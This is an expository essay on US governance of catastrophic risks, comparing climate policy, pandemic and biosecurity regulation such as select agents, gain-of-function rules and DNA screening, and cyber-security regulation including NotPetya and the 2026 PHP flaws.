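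The economist Stephen DeCanio credited cost-benefit analysis with helping the ozone treaty but thinks it hindered climate policy. In *Is Economics the Wrong Language for Addressing Climate Policy?*, he argues that economic reasoning drew attention to obstacles such as free riding and discounting. His more basic objection is to economists' usual test for a policy, which is whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. People in 2200 cannot send anything back to compensate those who pay for cleaner power today, so the test cannot be applied without a moral judgement about how much future people count.

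But the timing makes it hard to blame the price. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. The resolution contained no estimate of climate damage, and Nordhaus and Boyer's book came out three years later. Senators objected to the cost of a treaty and to the exemption of developing countries. A higher estimate of the risk of catastrophe would have addressed neither objection, and DeCanio says he is writing about the intellectual debate, not about what moved politicians.

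National self-interest does not fully explain climate policy either. In 2006 California passed a law to bring its emissions back to the 1990 level by 2020, although this alone would not measurably affect the climate. Sunstein treats the law as a puzzle and suggests that Californians hoped to encourage others and to make clean technology cheaper. Britain, with less than 2 percent of the world's emissions, was in a similar position when it passed a law in 2008 to cut its own by 80 percent by 2050. The next year its government stopped using the social cost of carbon to judge policies and instead set the carbon price at whatever was needed to reach the target.

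Setting a limit on warming treats the climate as a safety problem. Officials do not have to estimate the probability of catastrophe precisely, although someone still has to choose the limit. Nearly every country adopted a version of this approach in the Paris Agreement of 2015, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C. The approach has not settled who pays. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the policies then in force would lead to about 2.8°C of warming.

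## Engineered pandemics as a matter of listed germs and funded laboratories

American officials gave responsibility for climate change mostly to one agency, but divided responsibility for man-made pandemics among several. Such a pandemic could start with a germ that escaped from a laboratory by accident or one that somebody released on purpose, and past cases give little idea of how likely either is. The nearest thing to a precedent is the 1977 flu, whose virus so closely resembled strains from around 1950 that many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

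No American law covers the prevention of such pandemics as a whole. Three sets of rules each cover some of the work that might lead to one:

| Rules | Who must obey | What triggers them | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent rules | Anyone in the United States | Having, using or transferring a listed germ or toxin | Germs on no list |
| Policy on risky experiments | Institutions that take federal money for life sciences | Research that could make a germ more dangerous | Laboratories with no federal money |
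| DNA screening policy | Recipients of the same money, and suppliers that want their business | Buying synthetic DNA or a machine that makes it | Private buyers |

Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, told the Senate that the American approach had been evolving "as new threats emerge" (Wolinetz, 2024). Each set of rules does follow a particular scare.

### Named germs

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. The next year Congress told the health department to list the most dangerous germs and toxins, known as *select agents*, and to control their transfer. Federal law began to regulate simple possession only after the autumn of 2001, when somebody posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators and killed five people. Under a 2002 law,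 anyone who keeps a select agent must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture, admit inspectors and let the FBI check the staff.

The list has roughly sixty entries, including smallpox, Ebola and anthrax. The rules apply however a laboratory is funded, and possessing a listed germ without registration is a crime. Inspectors also have something definite to look for, such as plague bacteria in a freezer.

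Inspectors have much less power over germs that are not on the select agent list. In December 2022 a city official in Reedley, California, came across an unlicensed private laboratory in a warehouse. CDC inspectors found vials labelled with at least twenty infectious agents, including HIV and malaria, but no sign of a select agent, so the select agent rules gave them no power to act. A House committee later complained that CDC had refused to test the samples. The virus that causes COVID-19 isn't a select agent either, although since 2021 the list has included certain hybrids of it with the SARS virus of 2003. Leaving it off the list is sensible, because millions of people already carry it, but it means that inspectors relying on the list would not have flagged the virus behind the worst pandemic in a century.

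Registration also does not prevent misuse or mistakes by registered scientists and laboratories. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, who worked with anthrax at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove where the spores came from. In 2015 the Pentagon admitted that Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, had sent live anthrax for over a decade to dozens of laboratories that were expecting dead samples.

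The rules also made research more expensive. In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues compared scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the new laws. They found no sign that scientists had abandoned the subject, but each paper cost two to five times as much to produce as before. Some of that increase probably came from the rush of new funding, which paid for buildings and for training newcomers.

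### Seven kinds of experiment

Under a list of germs, a scientist who stores a virus is regulated much like one who is making it more contagious. In 2004 a National Academies committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at MIT, addressed the second kind of work in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a report on *dual-use* research, meaning legitimate work whose results could also help an attacker. The committee named seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they began, such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a germ to spread.

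The Asilomar organisers had set biological weapons aside in 1975. Fink's committee took them seriously, but proposed that university biosafety committees, which had grown out of Asilomar and worked under NIH's guidelines, handle the problem. It also proposed a national board with only advisory powers, which the government set up in 2004.

The board faced its first big test in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. NIH had paid for both projects, and no federal rule had required anyone to review them for possible misuse beforehand.

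In December 2011 the board asked two journals to leave out the details. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the researchers suspended their work until January 2013. In March 2012 the board reversed its decision after reading revised versions, and both papers appeared in full by June. The Dutch government had meanwhile made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his manuscript to the journal, treating the manuscript like a shipment of sensitive equipment.

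By then officials could argue only about whether to publish the results. A US government policy issued in March 2012 moved the decision earlier, to when agencies were considering grants. It required a review only when a project involved both one of 15 listed germs and toxins and one of seven kinds of experiment, much like those on Fink's list. H5N1 was among the 15, but no coronavirus was, even though SARS had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. A companion policy in 2014 made universities responsible for identifying such projects.

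Later in 2014, after a run of accidents in federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for *gain-of-function* research on flu, SARS and the related disease MERS. Such research gives a germ new or stronger abilities. NIH halted 21 projects and then let 10 of them continue. In 2017 a new framework replaced the pause. It applied to projects "reasonably anticipated" to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and had no list of germs.

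So few projects qualified that by early 2023 the health department had reviewed only a handful, and Congress's auditors complained that the department had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. NIH had also decided that a project it supported on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, did not need this review, because nobody had shown that the viruses could infect people. Those viruses were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have been its source, but a reviewer worried about new pandemics would want to look hardest at viruses whose effects on people are still unknown.

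The funding condition caused a separate argument in 2022, when scientists at Boston University made a hybrid coronavirus without consulting NIH. The university said that it had paid for the experiments itself and that its own safety committee and the city's health commission had approved them. Local rules of the kind Cambridge pioneered covered work that federal policy arguably did not.

### From a list to a test

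COVID-19 also exposed a problem with requiring high virulence for review. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times that government advisers proposed extending review beyond germs with a high fatality rate, because COVID-19 had devastated the world while killing a small share of the people it infected.

The government accepted part of this in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that the new policy would send more studies to special review, but fewer than an earlier proposal would have. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for stricter rules since the bird flu dispute, gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the projects under review.

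The U.S. government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) gave universities a year to prepare for the policy, which was to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to replace the policy and to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the meantime.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026, almost eleven months late. It supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and describes itself as a move from a list to a "risk-based approach". It covers any microorganism or biological toxin. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it is meant to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, one of seven results and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Most of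 the seven would have been familiar to Fink's committee, but recreating an extinct germ has been added. Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research, and an independent panel must recommend any project that might turn into it before they can fund the project.

Scientists must judge whether their own proposals are dangerous and sign a statement of their finding, and the panel may audit up to a quarter of the statements that report no danger. Anyone whose work unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research must stop and report it within 24 hours. After a violation, a researcher or a whole university can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

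The policy still works through grants. A university with federal money must report dangerous research that a private donor pays for, but the policy doesn't forbid it. For a laboratory without federal money, the government only "strongly" encourages similar precautions and warns that ignoring them may hurt a later application. It admits in a footnote that stopping all such research would take a new law. Purely computational work is also exempt, even when it produces a design for a new germ, unless it involves a foreign country or institution on a government blacklist. The select agent rules continue unchanged.

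NIH is making a similar change to the guidelines it first wrote after Asilomar. In an August 2026 draft, NIH (2026) proposed extending them beyond genetically altered material to natural germs that cause human disease, so that coverage would depend on the hazard rather than the technique. Compliance would remain a condition of NIH awards, as it has been since 1976.

### Orders for DNA

Someone who wants a listed germ may no longer need an existing sample of it. In 2002 researchers built poliovirus from chemically made DNA, and companies soon began checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes this screening as a series of reactions by companies and officials. In 2009 the US Department of Health and Human Services drafted its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded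 DNA Providers*, which suppliers were free to ignore.

In April 2024 the White House introduced a screening requirement that needed no new law. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, scientists with federal life-science grants would have to buy from suppliers that screened. The executive order of May 2025 sent this framework back for revision too, and its successor appeared on 5 November 2026.

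The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, describes the new policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must check orders and customers using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested. The software must report suspicious orders directly to federal authorities. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that approved software has not cleared. A university can lose its funding over one researcher's violation. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

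A person planning an attack is unlikely to use federal grant money, so the policy affects them only if suppliers choose to screen every customer, as many do. Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and NTI points out that they can charge less than firms that screen. A 2024 test by researchers at MIT found that most suppliers filled orders they should have questioned, so voluntary screening had not worked well.

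Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes that the grant rule will lead companies to screen all their customers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of American experts' reactions, also reports his warning that the policy will mean a great deal of extra work for university safety officers. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, objects that the policy applies only to new machines, not the many already in laboratories. NIST has received several new duties without a guaranteed budget for them.

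Bills in Congress would cover every supplier. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. It has sponsors from both parties. Major suppliers support the idea, and scientists and former White House officials called for it in an open letter that GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reported in June. Neither chamber's bill had become law when the November policy came out. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, sees another way to cover more suppliers, since foreign ones may adopt American standards to keep American customers.

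### Too loose and too strict

Some critics of these rules think they miss the work most likely to cause a catastrophe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026), for example, calls American biosecurity governance "structurally incapable" of detecting some classes of threat. Other critics think the rules obstruct ordinary work on disease. How much obstruction is worth accepting depends on the chance of a disaster, about which experts disagree widely.

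In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, of Johns Hopkins, tried to estimate the chance that work on enhanced flu viruses would start a pandemic. Accident reports suggested that someone catches an infection about twice in every thousand years of work in a single high-containment laboratory. They put the chance that such an infection would spread around the world at between 5 and 60 percent. Multiplying the two gives

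0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, and

0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012,

or roughly one chance in 10,000 to one in 1,000 for each laboratory-year. Allowing for the possible death tolls, they expected each such year to cost between 2,000 and 1.4 million lives.

Fouchier replied that the average laboratory was the wrong comparison. He calculated that with his own precautions, including protective equipment and vaccinated staff, his work would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of the risk is more than three million times higher. Fouchier's number depends on safeguards failing independently of one another, which is doubtful because one tired person may neglect several of them. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate may overstate the risk at an unusually careful laboratory. A large independent study, paid for by NIH and published in 2016, mostly compared experiments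 with one another and did not settle the absolute risk.

The accident rate in the first calculation came from reports that laboratories had to file under the select agent rules. The list of select agents may be a poor guide to the next pandemic, but without it there would have been even less data for the calculation.

The evidence of a burden on ordinary research is more concrete. Agencies paused 40 projects after the 2025 order, and about half concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden global catastrophe. The pause continued after the policy was published and ends only once agencies have issued guidance and set up the review panel. The policy gives two deadlines for this, mid-November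 2026 in one passage and mid-January 2027 in another.

The July policy's definitions may keep catching this kind of work. Its example of a significant consequence for public health is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, which a bad flu winter can cause. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lipsitch, who favors stricter rules, is also uneasy, and says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the results could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials apply the wording.

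People who find the rules too burdensome and people who find them too weak can both be right, because they object to different parts. Researchers feel burdened by the broad definition of danger, while the largest gap comes from tying the rules to federal funding. The 2026 policy greatly widened the definition, so a new or obscure germ no longer escapes review just because it isn't on a list. The change also gave tuberculosis researchers more paperwork, but it left companies that use their own money about as free as they were in 1976.

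It is less certain how much the funding gap matters. The government paid for most of the experiments that caused the biggest disputes, including the bird flu work, so conditions on grants would have covered them. The clearest exception came in 2017, when a Canadian team announced that it had used money from an American drug company to rebuild horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. Neither American rule applied, because horsepox was not a select agent and the team had no federal grant for the work.

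### What the anthrax letters bought

The rules described so far are meant to prevent an outbreak. Far more money went into preparing for one, and the 2001 anthrax letters largely determined the kind of outbreak planned for.

NIH spent $53 million on biodefence research in 2001 and about $1.6 billion in 2004. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter saying that the increase had distorted their field. By their count, NIH grants for work on six bacteria that weapons planners worried about, including anthrax and plague, had risen from 33 in the last five years of the 1990s to 497 in the four years after. Grants for other disease-causing microbes had fallen by 27 percent. NIH's leaders answered that biodefence was funded with new money that Congress would not otherwise have given to microbiology. That claim is hard to disprove, but it doesn't explain the fall in other grants,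 unless scientists had relabelled their projects to suit the new budget.

The bias is easier to see in what the government bought. Project BioShield, a 2004 law, set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for vaccines and drugs, but only against threats that the Department of Homeland Security had formally identified as dangerous in an attack. An unknown virus could not qualify. BioWatch, a network of air samplers in more than thirty cities, tests for a handful of likely weapon agents. By 2014 it had raised more than a hundred alarms, none caused by an attack.

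The national stockpile of medical supplies followed the same priorities. The New York Times found in 2021 that anthrax vaccine had taken nearly half the stockpile's yearly budget for much of the previous decade. The stockpile had handed out most of its high-grade masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. When COVID-19 arrived, it held about 12 million usable masks, and the health department thought a severe pandemic might require up to 3.5 billion.

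Spending on anthrax does not fully explain the missing masks. The stockpile's whole yearly budget, around half a billion dollars, would have bought only a fraction of 3.5 billion masks. Washington had also spent heavily on natural outbreaks. In 2005 President Bush asked for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic flu, and Congress gave most of it. But money for general readiness, which would help in any epidemic, shrank as memories of the anthrax letters faded. CDC's emergency grants to states fell from $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, before adjusting for inflation.

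### Preparing for anything

*Unprepared* (2017), the anthropologist Andrew Lakoff's history of how American officials came to think about epidemics, offers a different way of looking at this spending. An insurer or a traditional public health department counts how often a disease has struck to decide what prevention is worth. Cold War planners could not do that for nuclear war because no missile exchange had ever occurred. Instead, they imagined an attack in detail, worked out which hospitals and roads would fail, and tried to repair the weak points in advance. Lakoff calls this approach *preparedness*.

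He traces how the method spread from civil defence to floods and earthquakes, and then in the 1990s to disease. Some scientists who worried about new viruses also worried about biological weapons, and they argued that the same laboratories and stockpiles would serve against both. Much of the persuasion came through exercises. In June 2001, in an exercise called Dark Winter, former officials acted out a smallpox attack on the United States. They soon ran out of vaccine, and people could see the shortage without agreeing on how probable such an attack was.

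Preparedness is an unusual administrative category because planners designed it for events without precedent. It therefore avoids the difficulty that made catastrophe hard to price in climate policy. But preparedness exercises mostly expose what a government can fix quickly or buy. Lakoff contrasts this with older kinds of public health, which tried to improve the conditions that make people sick. Planners also cannot say how much preparation is enough, since they can always imagine a worse attack.

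The shared defences proved useful. BioShield also gave regulators the power to authorise unapproved medical products in an emergency, which Congress had wanted mainly for attacks. Officials used this power in December 2020 to release the first COVID-19 vaccines, months before full approval. When mpox, a relative of smallpox, spread through several continents in 2022, the United States had a suitable vaccine because it had spent years paying a Danish company to develop one against a smallpox attack. But it had let about 20 million doses expire without replacing them, so clinics ran short in the first months.

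COVID-19 was a harsher test. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index had ranked the United States first in the world for readiness, but more than a million Americans then died. Some of the failures fit the charge that officials had prepared for the wrong germs. The air samplers, for example, were useless. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the pandemic as a stress test that exposed failures in the wider system of biological monitoring.

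Other failures had little to do with weapons. CDC's first test kits were faulty, and governments hesitated over closures. South Korea approved working tests within weeks, helped by a procedure it had adopted after a 2015 MERS outbreak that killed 38 people there. That outbreak seems to have prepared the country better than the anthrax letters prepared the United States.

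## Cyber catastrophe as a cost that firms impose on others

In 1991 Winn Schwartau, an American security consultant, told a congressional committee to expect an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack through computers that would cripple the United States. The phrase caught on, and *Regulating Cyber-Security* (Sales 2013) quotes Richard Clarke, who later ran cyber policy at the White House, using it. Officials feared that electricity, banking and telephones would fail together, and they rehearsed for this much as they did for smallpox. In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, staff of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, posed as foreign hackers and got deep into military networks. Later that year a presidential commission reported that it saw no sign of an imminent attack on that scale, but that the weaknesses an attacker would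 need were widespread.

Private companies own about 85 percent of the country's critical infrastructure, according to Sales. In 1998 President Clinton assigned each industry a lead agency, such as EPA for water, but told the agencies to rely on markets and voluntary cooperation first. Since then the government has mostly acted on smaller, more familiar problems, such as stolen card numbers and losses that companies hid from shareholders.

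### Who pays for an insecure computer

In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge in England, gave economists a way to think about all of these problems. He argued that systems often fail because the people who could protect them don't bear the losses from failure. His best example was disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain the burden of proof usually fell on the customer and was almost impossible to meet. British banks grew careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, even though they spent more on security.

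Anderson also used the economist Hal Varian's observation that people will happily pay $100 for software that protects their own computer from viruses, but hardly anyone would pay $1 to stop the computer from being used in an attack on Amazon. In 2006 Anderson and Tyler Moore compared this externality to air pollution.

The comparison with pollution explains firms' incentives well, but it does not lead to the usual remedy, a charge for each unit of damage. A regulator can measure the sulphur leaving a chimney, but nobody can measure how much danger a neglected server adds to the internet. The harm may never occur, because it depends on whether somebody chooses to attack. Governments have used disclosure, lawsuits and minimum standards instead, and none has seriously tried to charge for insecurity by the unit.

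Eli Dourado, an economist then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, doubted that governments needed to do even that much. In *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* (2012) he accepted that insecurity creates externalities but pointed out that an externality does not always lead to a bad decision. Suppose an outage would cost a payments company $50 million and would cost everyone else $20 million. For $2 million a year, the company can reduce the yearly chance of an outage from 10 percent to 1 percent. That saves it

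0.09 × $50 million = $4.5 million,

so it buys the protection for its own sake and outsiders benefit for free. A further safeguard would cost $400,000 a year and reduce the chance to 0.5 percent. It would save the company $250,000, and would save the company and outsiders together

0.005 × $70 million = $350,000.

The company turns it down, and so would a regulator who counted everybody's losses. Dourado also thought that network operators police one another quite well. In 2008, for example, the internet providers of McColo, a Californian web host, cut it off because spammers were using it, and the world's spam fell by more than half almost immediately.

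His argument is strongest for ordinary breaches and weakens as the harm to outsiders grows. If the same outage would cost outsiders $1 billion, the second safeguard would be worth more than $5 million a year to society, but still only $250,000 to the company. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, so once a disaster is large enough to wipe it out, the prospect of a worse one gives it no extra reason to be careful.

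### Four borrowed bodies of law

Nathan Sales, a law professor who had worked on homeland security, started from the possibility of a cyber catastrophe. He complained that legal scholars saw cyber attacks almost entirely as crimes or acts of war, which led them to think about punishing attackers. He proposed treating the companies that run critical infrastructure as regulated businesses whose poor defences endanger others, and looked for tools in four existing bodies of law.

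| Body of law | Resemblance to cyber security | What Sales would borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Outsiders bear part of the cost of a break-in | Standards that the industry helps to write |
| Antitrust | Competitors fear that sharing warnings will look like collusion | An exemption for sharing them |
| Product liability | Companies seldom pay people harmed by attacks on their products | Damages for carelessness, and immunity for meeting the standards |
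| Public health | Infected machines infect others | Reports like those from hospitals, quarantine and spare capacity |

Sales recast the problem to widen the range of responses, though recasting usually narrows a problem. His public health comparison is the most useful for a catastrophe, because epidemiologists study how harm spreads through a population as well as how well each person is protected. Versions of some of his ideas later became law. In 2015 Congress gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats, and some lawmakers now want to extend that exemption to AI. In 2022 Congress told infrastructure companies to report serious attacks to the government.

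Sales also thought the government should look first at power companies and other utilities, whose customers cannot leave and whose likely attackers include foreign intelligence services. He was less worried about online shops, which he thought might already protect themselves adequately against ordinary hackers because they compete for customers. For many years, American enforcement concentrated on shops, hotels and credit agencies.

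### Notices, lawsuits and filings

Those businesses held personal data, and the law on personal data was the easiest to apply. In 2003 California began requiring companies to tell residents when someone stole their unencrypted personal information. By 2018 every state had a similar law. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues estimated in 2011 that these laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6 percent.

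The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer-protection agency, has a general power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It used that power to sue the Wyndham hotel group after hackers broke into its network three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole card details from more than 600,000 guests. An appeals court confirmed in 2015 that the commission could treat poor security as unfair to consumers. In 2019 the credit agency Equifax, which had failed to fix a known flaw in a piece of free web software, agreed to pay at least $575 million over a breach affecting 147 million people. Sums that large give companies a strong reason to protect personal data.

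In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring listed companies to announce a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Investors care about the company's losses, which may be a small part of the total harm. In May 2021 criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast. The company closed the pipeline for most of a week and paid a ransom of $4.4 million, while petrol stations across the south-east ran out of fuel. Even if the rule had existed then, it would not have applied to Colonial, which was not listed.

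Within weeks the Transportation Security Administration, better known for searching airline passengers, replaced its voluntary advice for pipelines with binding orders. The power grid's cyber standards, compulsory since 2008, come closest to addressing the original fear. They are strictest for the facilities whose loss would do the most damage to the grid. One threshold is 1,500 megawatts of generation at a single plant, which is a sensible way to identify the most important plants. But a hundred small plants that all depend on the same software could together be just as important, even if each falls below the threshold.

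### Cyber checks for waterworks

The United States has about 150,000 public water systems, many with only a handful of staff. The states inspect each system every few years in a *sanitary survey*, which covers its water source, treatment, pumps, storage and management. The utility has to correct any significant deficiency the inspector finds. In March 2023 EPA told the states to include cyber security in these surveys. It reasoned that its rules already required inspectors to examine "equipment" and "operation", and that computers now operate much of the equipment.

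This was pure recasting, because EPA neither asked for a new statute nor wrote a new regulation. It described its memorandum as an interpretation of decades-old rules. That description was reasonable, since a hacker who could alter the chlorine level would endanger people drinking the water in the same way as a broken pump. Inspectors already had a schedule and the power to require repairs. EPA also gave them a checklist of basic precautions, and states could use outside assessors or run a separate programme instead.

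Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued in April, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that EPA had created a new duty without the public consultation that a new rule requires. In 2018 Congress had already told systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their own risks, including cyber attack, and certify to EPA that they had done so. It had exempted smaller systems and not mentioned sanitary surveys. The utilities added that inspectors knew about pumps and bacteria, not computer networks, and that small towns would have to pay for the repairs.

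In July a federal appeals court suspended the memorandum while it considered the case. EPA withdrew it in October, so no court decided whether the interpretation was lawful. The procedural objection was strong, but a formal rule would have taken years, and a court might still have found that it conflicted with the 2018 law.

About six weeks after the withdrawal, hackers whom American agencies linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard took over a controller at a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched to manual operation and the water stayed safe. The group had broken into at least 75 controllers of the same make, at water utilities and elsewhere. A basic precaution on EPA's checklist would probably have stopped them, but because surveys are three or more years apart, inspectors could have reached only a fraction of the utilities by then.

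The self-assessments that Congress preferred were not working well either. In May 2024 EPA reported that more than 70 percent of the systems it had recently inspected were violating basic requirements of the 2018 law. Utility associations favoured an industry body that would write standards under EPA's supervision, like the one the power industry has. A 2024 bill to create such a body did not pass in that Congress.

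### A thousand firms and one flaw

A stronger checklist would have made each waterworks safer, but it would not have shown EPA how many of them depended on the same controller. The danger is *correlated failure*, in which one shared cause produces many losses at once.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance per year of an attack that costs the company $10 million. If the attacks are independent, about ten companies are attacked in a typical year, for a total loss of $100 million, and the chance of thirty or more being attacked in the same year is below one in a million. Now suppose instead that all 1,000 use the same program, and that each year there is a 1 percent chance of someone attacking all of them through it. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but on average one year in 100 has a $10 billion loss and the rest have none.

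Each company's risk is the same in both cases, so an inspector who visits one company at a time cannot tell the cases apart. The second case would actually cost more than $10 billion, because a thousand companies would be competing for the same repair specialists while their suppliers were also out of action.

Firm-by-firm rules can still help. If they halve the chance that the attack succeeds at each company, they halve the expected loss in either case. But the rules can also make failures more correlated by leading companies to buy the same protection. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The affected organisations had installed the software to protect themselves, and some probably also to satisfy auditors and insurers.

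### NotPetya and the war exclusion

On 27 June 2017 a destructive program now called NotPetya spread from a small Ukrainian software company, whose accounting package most businesses in Ukraine used to file their taxes. The United States and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. The program quickly reached multinational companies with offices in Ukraine and then the rest of their networks. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Wired collected these company losses in 2018:

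| Company | Business | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines | $870 million |
| FedEx, through its subsidiary TNT | Parcels | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain | Building materials | $384 million |
| Maersk | Shipping | $300 million |
| Mondelez | Food | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Household goods | $129 million |

Maersk, which handled about a fifth of the world's container shipping, had to rebuild nearly its whole computer network. Merck borrowed doses of one of its own vaccines from the federal stockpile.

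None of the American rules was much use against NotPetya. It destroyed data without exposing it, so breach notification rules were mostly irrelevant, and no American regulator had authority over the Ukrainian accounting software used to distribute it. Microsoft had released a patch months earlier for one of the weaknesses the attackers used, so better patching would have reduced the damage, but the malware could also spread to patched machines.

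Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers. Several refused to pay because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeal court agreed in 2023. The judges held that the exclusion referred to military action, and that an ordinary reader would not take it to include an attack on accounting software that spread to a drug company far from any war. The remaining insurers, with about $700 million at stake, settled in January 2024. Mondelez had settled a similar $100 million claim against Zurich in 2022.

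Insurers had more reason than any regulator to notice correlated failure, because one attack could produce claims from thousands of customers in the same week. They responded by excluding it from coverage. From March 2023, Lloyd's of London required its members' cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function, which is roughly the scenario called an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Insurance can still encourage companies to guard against ordinary crime, but victims or taxpayers would bear most of the cost of the largest attacks.

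### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The weakest software component that firms share may have no owner with the money to maintain it. PHP, a free programming language, runs about 70 percent of the world's websites, yet the foundation that maintains it had only one full-time staff member, according to The Express Tribune's *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). In 2024 researchers found several bugs in PHP that were left unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Earlier this year, the security company Calif used AI to help turn old flaws of this kind into working attacks.

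Calif warned the foundation, and the two spent months quietly getting fixes to the biggest web-hosting companies before releasing them to everyone on 21 October. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) credits this coordination with largely averting a wave of mass hacks. He adds that "we got lucky", because the flaws were hard to exploit.

No regulator was responsible for PHP. The foundation was not selling a product, held almost no personal data and had no shareholders. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps protect civilian networks, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using. Its one strong power is to order civilian federal agencies to fix those flaws by a set date. CISA added the PHP flaws on 26 October and gave agencies until 29 October to fix them (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*).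 Everyone else received only advice from security agencies, which told website owners to install the fixes or go offline (Kelly, 2026, *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*).

The catalogue lists a flaw only once there is evidence of real attacks. This keeps agencies from working on thousands of flaws that no one will ever use, but it also meant the binding order came five days after the public fix. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) dates Amazon's first record of an attempted attack to four days before the fix. Many operators spent 21 October working out whether they used PHP at all. A company-by-company rule could have helped by requiring them to know this already.

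Afterwards people asked whether the alarm had been justified, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, raises the possibility that it was "mass hysteria". By late October the best public evidence of successful attacks came from a researcher's decoy servers, though an Israeli security firm also claimed that attackers had taken over 25 real ones. The small toll could mean that the danger was exaggerated, or that months of preparation mostly contained a serious threat.

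### Weak codes, announced on 5 December

Websites, banks and phones rely on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. On 5 December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the announcement and withheld their methods. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

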